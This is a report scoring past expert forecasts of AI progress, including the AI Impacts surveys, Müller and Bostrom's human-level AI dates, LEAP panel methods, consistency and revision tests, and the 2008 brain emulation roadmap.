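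Both points are weaker than they look, because the forecast for the essay depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for years gave 2023, while those asked for probabilities gave a 25% chance by 2026 and 50% by 2036. The combined curve puts it at 2026. The first group was right, but admirers and critics of the survey can each cite the group that supports their view.

The balance of six and six also depended on when Alexander graded the tasks. Fifteen tasks had a median of 2026, so in 2023 he could count any that AI had already managed as early, but he could not yet count the rest as late. He graded six of the 15 as done. The other nine became late in mid-2026 unless AI had managed them in the meantime.

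Alexander and Levermore also disagreed about the facts, although they were grading at nearly the same time. Levermore marked the essay milestone as not done because he had found no case of a school essay written entirely by ChatGPT that earned high marks. The survey required the essay to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, but it didn't specify the school, the teacher or the number of attempts.

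### Eight tasks at the ten-year mark

Respondents in the fixed-years half stated their ten-year chances directly, so these can now be scored without fitting a curve. The table below scores them for eight tasks from language, mathematics, music, games and robotics. It is this report's own illustration, and several of its verdicts are doubtful.

The first two tasks are fairly safe to count as achieved. Levermore and Alexander both judged that AI could write simple Python code by 2023. The survey arguably required a system that had seen only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, whereas language models have read many sorting programs in training, but this doesn't affect the score because a 50% forecast scores the same either way. Whether AI could write the essay was debatable in early 2023 but is hard to dispute now.

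The verdict on the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, is inferred from AI results on harder problems. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, the gold-medal standard, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI reached 94% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with known answers, by September 2026. A lab with such a system could almost certainly have matched the best Putnam entrants within a year of mid-2026.

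The other five verdicts come from Levermore's findings in February 2023. AI may well have done some of these tasks since then, so the last column gives the squared gap if the verdict is wrong.

| Task | Chance by mid-2026 | Verdict | Basis | Squared gap | If the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for a simple sorting method | 50% | Done | Levermore, Alexander | 0.25 | 0.25 |
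| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 25% | Done | Alexander | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | Done (inferred) | Todd, AI Forecast Ledger | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | Not done (doubtful) | Levermore | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 70% | Not done (doubtful) | Levermore | 0.49 | 0.09 |
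| Play a random new game like a human novice after ten minutes | 25% | Not done (doubtful) | Levermore | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 55% | Not done (doubtful) | Levermore | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 30% | Not done (doubtful) | Levermore | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Average | | | | 0.34 | |

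The experts' eight probabilities have a Brier score of 0.34, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. They look almost perfectly calibrated on the totals alone, because the probabilities add up to 2.9 expected successes and the table shows three.

The total looks good because the experts' errors offset each other. They expected 0.8 successes among the Python code, the essay and the Putnam, and all three succeeded. They expected 2.1 among the song, the two games and the two robot tasks, and none succeeded. The Brier score penalizes each milestone's error separately, so the errors do not cancel out there.

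Five of the verdicts are more than three years old and may be out of date. Whichever way those five are decided, the average stays between 0.28 and 0.51. The Putnam affects the average more than any of them, since it contributes a third of the total. Without it, the other seven tasks average 0.26. If AI has since managed most of the doubtful tasks, the experts' errors no longer cancel out, and they expected too little of AI across the board.

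The pattern by field was already visible in Levermore's verdicts on all 32 tasks, so it doesn't depend on the choice of these eight. He remarked that AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics. Twelve of the tasks mainly involve speech, translation, writing or answering questions. The experts' dates implied 2.7 successes among these after 5.5 years, and Levermore counted five. Among the seven that involve playing games, the dates implied 3.3 successes and he counted one, at poker.

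Some of the game forecasts may have been right even though AI hadn't beaten the best players, because the survey's definition might count a task as feasible even if nobody attempted it. Labs may simply have lost interest in the games. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of StarCraft 2 players without beating the very best, and the company moved on to other work. Angry Birds, a puzzle game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, is an even better example, because few labs had much reason to try it. The fixed-years half gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players by 2026, higher than for any other task, but Levermore and Alexander both found in 2023 that it hadn't happened. The argument is weaker for laundry, because a robot that folded clothes as fast as shop staff would be worth a lot of money.

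The result also depends on which half of the sample we score. If we draw straight lines through the medians from the fixed-probabilities half, we get 4.5 expected successes on the same eight tasks and a Brier score of 0.45. That half put the chance of folding laundry and of winning at StarCraft at 90% each.

Of the full list of 32 tasks, Levermore counted ten as achieved in 2023. The essay and the Putnam bring the total to 12, before adding anything else AI has learned to do since then. The total has therefore probably passed the 12.9 that the fixed-years half expected. Whether it has reached the 18 that the other half expected depends mostly on games, robots and a few difficult translation tasks.

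### Dating finished tasks to the future

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A partly overlapping team ran a similar survey in 2019. The repeats show whether researchers revised their dates sensibly as evidence came in.

The 2019 round received 296 usable replies from people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. Zhang and colleagues report that these respondents expected several tasks sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The forecast date for AI writing a best-selling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, both calculated by the newer method, and respondents were also more optimistic about pop songs and LEGO sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, may explain the shift on novels, which would mean respondents had noticed the right development three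 years before ChatGPT.

The 2022 round looks much worse. The survey team kept the old wording and tasks, including some that AI had already done. Pluribus, an AI program, beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander lists two more such cases, sorting images and writing simple Python code. He dates both to 2021, while the respondents predicted 2025.

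He considers the excuse that respondents found it strange to be asked about something already done, and so assumed the question meant something harder. To test this, he looks at five tasks that three judges thought ChatGPT accomplished about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had no such reason to reinterpret these questions, since the tasks had not yet been done. The median forecasts were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

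This is good evidence against the excuse, but some of the verdicts are generous. Three of the survey's tasks involve answering questions, and two of those require a system to find answers on the internet and beat an expert who also has internet access. ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out, and it often made up facts. A stricter judge would have dated these tasks a year or two later, still earlier than the respondents expected.

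Alexander's headline figure for the 2022 survey is that nine tasks came earlier than expected and none came late. None could have come late, because every median date in the survey was still in the future when he wrote. The same selection effect made early arrivals look too common in Lehmann's simulation. A more useful figure is that eight of the nine tasks arrived before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, we would expect only about three such arrivals, even if all 32 tasks had reached their 10% dates by then. The respondents' forecasts were therefore too slow, although one advance in language models accounts for most of the eight.

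Alexander suspects that many respondents don't have a date in mind. They judge a task to be of medium difficulty and say "five to ten years", whatever the year. If everyone did this, the median dates would have moved back six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas they would not have moved if everyone had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new. The date for the typical task moved back three years. On this account, the 2016 respondents looked accurate partly because five to ten years was about right for language tasks at the time, and the 2022 respondents gave similar answers when the tasks were only months away.

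The theory explains a lot, but it doesn't fit the mathematics forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for matching the best Putnam entrants moved 24 years earlier, from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, from 2066 to 2037. People who merely repeated a comfortable distance would have moved both dates later. The 2027 date for the Putnam now looks like one of the better forecasts in the series.

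The 2023 survey was far larger than its predecessors and took place after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 replies and about 250 estimates per task. Of the 32 tasks carried over from 2022, researchers now expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average date became one year earlier. That is a small change after a year in which AI had visibly done several things on the list. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks that the paper compares with 2016. The researchers again gave the large majority of tasks, this time 33 of 39, at least even odds within ten years.

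### Mathematics, decades early

Respondents in 2016 expected proving new theorems to take AI the longest of the 32 tasks. Those asked how many years it would take to reach even odds gave a median of 50, and those asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 5%. The Putnam mathematics competition came second to last. Angry Birds had the earliest date for even odds of any task except poker. Ten years later, AI is better at mathematics than at almost anything else on the list, so the experts had part of the order nearly reversed.

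The theorem task requires AI to prove publishable results "routinely and autonomously" and to think of the theorems itself. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, which surely meets the standard for publication. But people had posed those problems, so it is less clear that AI meets the second requirement. If we count the task as done, the 5% forecast gets a squared gap of 0.90, as the Putnam forecast did. The two are nearly a single error, since the same advance in mathematical reasoning settled both.

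Researchers were still making this error in December 2024. The survey that month asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the Riemann proof to Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge, and notes that Claude later shortened the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

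A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early solution. If we assume a constant yearly risk and even odds by the end of 2054, researchers gave it about a 4% chance by September 2026, which yields a squared gap of 0.92 and a log score of −3.2. Events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, and this one stands out among the survey's questions because it came so early, so judging the whole survey by it would be unfair. Still, it agrees with the results for the Putnam and for theorems, and together they suggest a real blind spot.

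Forecasters outside the survey did little better. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict what happened, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Problems. Nobody can score that, because they attached no date or probability to it, but it fits the survey respondents' view that AI would reach mathematics near the end.

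Todd's account of his own mistake may explain the researchers' mistake too. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Anyone who believed in that gap could see AI do well in competitions without changing their forecast for when it would solve a Millennium Problem. AI solved 40% of FrontierMath at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, the month of the Navier–Stokes proof.

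## Forecasts of human-level AI, where no outcome is agreed

The best-known forecasts are about human-level AI, but there is no test for it that everyone accepts, as there could be for whether a robot folds laundry as fast as a shop assistant. In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived. A few months later, the median expert on a large forecasting panel expected a demanding version of it in 2050. Anyone scoring the early forecasts has to choose a definition or find a method that doesn't need an outcome.

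### Who answered the early surveys

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eleven were in academia, including six PhD students, and all but four of the 21 were actively doing AI research. People who attend such a conference have usually decided that AGI is worth pursuing, so they probably expect it sooner than other researchers do.

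Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for solving problems like a third-grade pupil, 2040 for passing the Turing test, and 2045 for science worthy of a Nobel Prize. None of those years has come. One respondent warned that advances in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". People now debate much the same question about language models.

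The four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave different dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined there as AI that can match a typical person in most professions.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
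| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies, and their median of 2040 is also the overall median. The other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. If the most cited researchers had replied at the same rate as the AGI attendees, people would probably now quote a later date. All four groups' 10% dates have passed, but none of their 50% dates have.

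Two older polls include more forecast dates that have already passed. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 people said when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Six said within ten years, which was wrong, and 100 said either more than fifty years or never. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists about when computing would reach the level of an adult human. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that their median answer was fifty years, which would be 2022. Few other median forecasts of human-level AI have reached their date. Whether this one looks accurate may depend on what one thinks of ChatGPT, which came out that November. But Michie apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some people who chose 50 may have had 35 in mind.

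### Ninety-five published dates

The 95 dates that Armstrong and Sotala examined came from public statements rather than survey answers. Two researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI for them, 95 of which gave some kind of date, and Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's date if the entry was itself a survey. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that the list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stands by.

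Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert", 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39%). The experts disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years between their dates. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions where the researchers could estimate life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

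Their best-known conclusion, that experts' dates look just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data has no column for expertise. The pair had used a column recording how each person reached their prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label covered experts who gave no reasons, but also non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Brooks and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

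| Group | Placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Placed AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts differ, but this doesn't show that experts are more accurate. The AGI researchers' forecasts are more like the futurists' than like those of other AI researchers. A cleaned version of the data, described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, suggests the same. Among predictions made since 2000, the median AGI researcher expected AI in 2033 and the median among other AI researchers was 2051. These dates can't both be right, and the data don't show which group to believe. Sotala accepts the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, but argues that experts are still poor at dating AI because they disagree with each other,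 many of their past dates have failed, and the task gives them no feedback to learn from. That seems right, although it is a weaker claim than the original.

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate problem. Fifteen of the 95 dates had already passed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala noticed that these failed predictions had about the same time horizons as the whole set. They concluded that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts objects that failures are bound to be mostly short-range predictions, because the long-range ones have not had time to fail. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 people made equal numbers of predictions 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. By the end of 2010, half of the failures would be 10-year predictions, although these make up only a third of the total. If the failures instead resemble the whole set, people's prediction habits must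 have changed. However, AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly and found that they look similar, which is some evidence that people kept making the same kind of guess.

More of the 95 dates have passed since 2012, but no more than about half can have passed in total, because the median is 2030. The 15 early failures count as failures under any reasonable definition of human-level AI. Whether forecasts for the last few years failed depends on the definition used.

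The collection also leans towards early dates. AI Impacts compared it with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to say so in public, so a scorer who relies on published statements will tend to conclude that the field expected it sooner than it did.

### Two readings of "arrived"

In the Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They start from Turing's question of whether a machine could show the flexible, general competence of human thought well enough to pass as a person, and they take a test result from March 2025 as the answer. Some critics reply that language models work quite differently from minds. That may matter for the philosophy of intelligence, but it matters little for scoring the forecasts, since the surveys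 defined the machines by their abilities.

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used a much stricter definition of AGI, given in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system had to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave 2047.

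The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees at some point this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, an even chance of AGI comes when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the panel's dates puts that at about 2057. This is approximate, because the medians come from separate answers, but quoting "50% by 2050" makes the panel sound more confident than it was.

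The Nature article and the panel don't really contradict each other. Someone could hold both that today's chatbots have human-level intelligence in Turing's sense and that no system on sale outperforms 90% of lawyers, accountants and engineers at nearly everything they do. Problems arise when a scorer uses one of these standards to resolve a forecast made with a different one.

The table scores two of Müller and Bostrom's groups under both readings to show how much the choice of reading matters. It uses the same straight-line method as before. For the "arrived" reading, it uses 2025, the year of the result that Chen and colleagues rely on.

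| Forecast | Chance by end of 2026 | Log score, not yet | Log score, came in 2025 | Average yearly Brier, not yet | Average yearly Brier, came in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference attendees | 19% | −0.21 | −3.81 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Most cited AI researchers | 13% | −0.14 | −4.17 | 0.005 | 0.11 |

The first row also applies to all 170 respondents together, whose 10% and 50% dates were the same as those of the AGI attendees. If HLMI has not arrived, the most cited researchers did slightly better, by a likelihood ratio of 1.07. If it arrived in 2025, the AGI attendees did better, by 1.44. Which group did better therefore depends on the definition of HLMI, but neither ratio is large enough to justify trusting one group much more than the other.

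Human-level AI has probably not arrived yet under Müller and Bostrom's own wording. Many professions involve physical work, such as nursing, plumbing and cooking, and robots cannot do most of these as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom wrote that a machine meeting their definition would very likely pass a Turing test, but a machine could pass the test without meeting the definition. They also conceded that they should perhaps have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. LEAP's definition doesn't settle the matter either, because it requires more skill than theirs but excludes physical work, so a machine could meet either definition without meeting the other.

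### Scoring forecasters against each other

Intersubjective scoring compares a forecast with other people's judgement, so it doesn't require an agreed outcome. Proxy scoring, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues described in 2017, replaces the missing outcome with a stand-in, such as the average of everyone else's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters try to predict another group's forecasts. If both groups are competent and cannot coordinate, each member's best guess about the other group's forecast is often their best guess about the truth.

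A little algebra shows when this works. Suppose an event has a true chance p, the forecaster says q, and the group's average is p plus a shared bias b plus some random error. The forecaster's expected squared gap from the group is then:

(q − p − b)² + variance of the random error

The forecaster does best by stating p, as with the ordinary Brier score, only if the group has no bias. Otherwise, the forecaster does best by copying the group's bias, and one who states the true chance loses b².

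The Putnam forecast from the 2016 survey can test the method of scoring forecasters against their peers, because respondents gave AI a 5% chance and it has almost certainly succeeded. Measured against peers in 2016, a person who agreed with the 5% would have had a perfect score of 0, and one who said 60% would have had a poor score of 0.30. Measured against the outcome, the first would score 0.90 and the second 0.16. Respondents were roughly right about the overall pace of progress by early 2023, so closeness to the group would have been a reasonable guide on that question. The method fails when a field as a whole makes the same mistake, which is when we most want to identify the people who forecast better.

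A 2022 tournament on existential risk paid participants partly for predicting each other's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that those who did this best also gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Predicting colleagues' forecasts is a different skill from predicting what will happen in 2100, and nobody has shown yet that people who are good at one are good at the other over such long periods, so the result does not establish that the lower estimates are better. The organizers plan to check for a link by comparing accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050.

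Intersubjective questions are also easy to misreport, as a dispute over LEAP showed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The report originally said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

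The panel had answered a different question, which Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) quotes in full: what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match? The answer is a share of votes. Bouchard compares it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

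titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* gives a worked example of how far an expert's probability can be from the vote share they should predict. In a slightly adapted version, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, which is the best answer if the scorer squares the errors. If the scorer uses absolute errors, the best answer is 20%. The expected share would equal the expert's 23% if they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct.

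The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But readers still can't tell what the experts believed, because some of them probably misread the question too. One superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so. The researchers defended the design by saying that they can score forecasts against a vote in 2030, while people may still disagree about which scenario came true. titotal accepts this but would also ask panelists for their own probability. Asking for both would be clearly better, because the researchers could then report what experts believe and still test how well those experts know their colleagues.

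The 2030 vote may also be difficult because AI may match some parts of a scenario and not others. In the slow scenario, AI systems rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. Bouchard considered even this scenario too ambitious as a minimum, while some panelists told the researchers in 2025 that AI had already achieved it. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics that people had worked on for generations, so that part of the scenario is already out of date, although the part about household robots may not be. The votes will depend partly on how panelists weigh such mismatches against each other.

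### Checking forecasts for consistency

A scorer can detect when forecasts contradict each other without knowing what will happen. For example, if one event guarantees another, the first should never be given a higher probability than the second.

The forecasts in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues are badly inconsistent. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, while "full automation of labour" requires unaided machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, it seems full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The corresponding dates in the 2022 survey were 2060 and 2164, and the 2016 survey also had a gap of more than sixty years.

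We can turn this into a score. The 2023 forecast for full automation was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so a straight line gives about 15% by 2047, compared with 50% for HLMI. Replace both numbers with their average, 32.5%, and compare the Brier scores for each possible outcome:

| Situation at the end of 2047 | Brier score for 50% and 15% | Brier score for 32.5% and 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has arrived | 0.136 | 0.106 |
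| Full automation but not HLMI | 0.486 | 0.281 |
| Both have arrived | 0.486 | 0.456 |

The average does better in every case, so we already know that the survey's pair of forecasts is worse than it needed to be, even though nobody can check it for another 21 years. We still don't know whether 2047 or 2116 is closer to the truth.

Grace and colleagues are careful about what caused the 69-year gap. They told only the people asked about HLMI to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others first had to consider when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have imagined employers actually replacing workers, although the question was about feasibility. No one contradicted themselves,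 because different people answered the two questions, and each person could have been consistent if respondents understood the questions as being about different things. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come mostly from the wording rather than from differences between the two groups.

Answers to the HLMI question alone also varied with its framing. Respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% put that date 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 is a compromise between the two, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which framing is more accurate.

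*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that AI systems whose forecasts contradicted each other less also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. This is some evidence that consistency goes with accuracy, but the questions were short-range. Consistency is also easy to achieve on its own, since a person who gives human-level AI a 0% chance in every year, under every definition, never contradicts themselves. A consistency test can therefore expose a bad set of forecasts, but passing it is weak evidence that the forecasts are good.

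### Checking how forecasts change

Forecasters who expect to raise their probability next year should raise it now. Their present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, so nobody with the same information should be able to predict which way it will move.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test from this principle. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. This is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They then square each change in the forecast and add up the squares. For a consistent forecaster, this total should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. For example, a forecaster might start at 30%, go to 60%, back to 30%, up to 60% again and finally to 0% when the event fails to happen. The squared changes add up to 0.63, but the uncertainty fell by only 0.21. One such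 record could be bad luck, but many would show that the person overreacts to news.

This principle is easy to misapply to dates. AI Impacts notes that a reasonable forecast can look the same after time has passed, so someone who always says that AI is 20 years away isn't necessarily refusing to learn, though critics have read the clustering in Armstrong and Sotala's data that way. Suppose that in 2012 a person thought AI had the same small chance of arriving every year, with an even chance by 2032. If it still hasn't arrived in 2026 and they have learned nothing else, they will again say 20 years, and their probability for 2032 will have dropped from 50% to 19%. This drop was predictable if AI failed to arrive, but in 2012 they also saw a 38% chance that AI would arrive by 2026, which would have raised the probability to 100%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two possibilities average to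 the original 50%.

The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. It moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Measured from the year of each survey, the forecast wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24.

The Augenblick and Rabin test requires the probability for a fixed year. The 2022 survey gave 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which implies about 33% by 2047. A year later, the figure for 2047 was 50%. The squared change is 0.028, and the uncertainty should have fallen by about that much, but it rose by 0.028. This pattern, which looks like an overreaction, occurs whenever someone starts below 50% and receives news that moves them up towards it. The test only becomes informative over many revisions, and this series has one large revision.

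The survey's forecasts for individual tasks are better evidence that the revision was predictable. In 2022, respondents gave future dates for tasks that AI could already do, and anyone who noticed this had good reason to expect earlier dates in the next survey. Still, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and forecasters are supposed to react to real surprises.

Different people also answered each survey, whereas the principle applies to one person's beliefs. The 2022 survey covered two conferences, and the 2023 survey covered six publication venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that only 15% of those contacted replied and that the survey team offered them $50. A change in who replied could shift the date without anyone changing their mind. It probably doesn't explain a 13-year shift, because Grace and colleagues found that adding venues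 made no notable difference. The largest regional gap they mention is 11 years, with people who had studied in Asia expecting HLMI sooner. If their share had risen by 20 percentage points, the date would have moved by only about two years.

A panel that keeps the same members avoids this problem, and LEAP has begun to build such a record. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, towards the experts' view. If they keep moving up in later rounds, their revisions will be predictable, which would mean that they have been reacting too slowly. Members who never change their answer will look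 consistent on this test while the question stays open, even if they have stopped paying attention.

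## Conditional claims in essays and debates

Many essays about AI give no dates. They argue that if one thing happens, another will follow. Armstrong and Sotala count "if A, then B" as a genuine prediction, because people who believe it expect a different future from people who don't. It can be scored as follows:

- If A has not happened, the claim is void, which means it is neither right nor wrong.
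- If A has happened, B is scored like any other forecast, including any deadline attached to it.
- If A has partly happened, the claim can be tested only as far as its author said that B would come by degrees.

Formal logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. A scorer who followed that rule would give a perfect record to someone whose predictions all depended on conditions that were never met.

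If the forecaster also gave a probability for A, that probability can be scored separately. Suppose someone gives A a 20% chance, and B a 90% chance if A happens. If A doesn't happen, they get a squared error of 0.04 for A and no score for B. If both happen, their log score is ln 0.2 + ln 0.9 = −1.71, the same as for a single 18% forecast that both would happen. The first term shows how well they foresaw A and the second how well they understood what A would lead to, and the same person can be good at one and bad at the other.

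When a forecast's condition is only partly met, the outcome can help test a claim that the effect grows gradually, but not a claim about what happens once the condition is fully met. Similarly, a pan of water at 60°C can help test whether water gets hotter the longer the stove is on, but not whether it boils at 100°C.

### Conditions added later

A scorer who reads a new condition into a claim after its date has passed can excuse almost any failed forecast. In 2001 the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but called the guess "heavily contingent on funding levels". A scorer has to consider that condition because it was part of the original forecast. But nobody can say whether the institute received enough money, because it never named a sum. The fair verdict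 is a miss, with a note that the institute had expressed doubt.

A defender of Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that AI by 2020 could have been plausible if computer chips had improved faster and more talented people had entered the field. Yudkowsky stated neither condition in the passage that gives the dates. If scorers accept conditions added after the fact, they can declare any missed forecast void.

Looking for unstated assumptions is still useful for understanding an argument. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend it because it shows what two sides really disagree about. They also note that adding an assumption makes a prediction more likely to be true, but the prediction then no longer applies to futures where the assumption fails. A scorer should therefore grade the original claim and treat the version with the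 added assumption as a new forecast, made on the day someone proposed it.

### The brain emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described how researchers might copy a brain into software by slicing a preserved brain, scanning the slices in fine detail and running a model built from the scans. They concluded that if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons captures enough detail, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. They also assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. Their two extrapolations gave 2033 and 2068 as the dates when a $1 million computer would be fast enough to run an emulation at this level of detail.

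They listed their assumptions in advance, so a scorer doesn't have to guess them. The table compares the main assumptions with the state of the field as described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Condition stated in 2008 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A computer can reproduce everything in brain activity that affects behaviour | Not settled |
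| Researchers need to understand the brain's parts and their interactions, not the whole | Not settled |
| Below some level of detail, the finer workings can be ignored | Open: nobody knows which biological details matter |
| Researchers understand the parts at that level well enough to model them | Not met: most models omit the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond |
| A practical computer can run the model | Met for insect-sized nervous systems with simplified neurons, not for detailed mammal brains |
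| Simulating the brain and some of the body is enough | Open |

The condition about the level of detail matters most. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no such level exists. Most participants at their 2007 workshop expected the level to lie between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells, while two thought early emulations might need details of individual proteins. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the required level of detail a central unresolved question.

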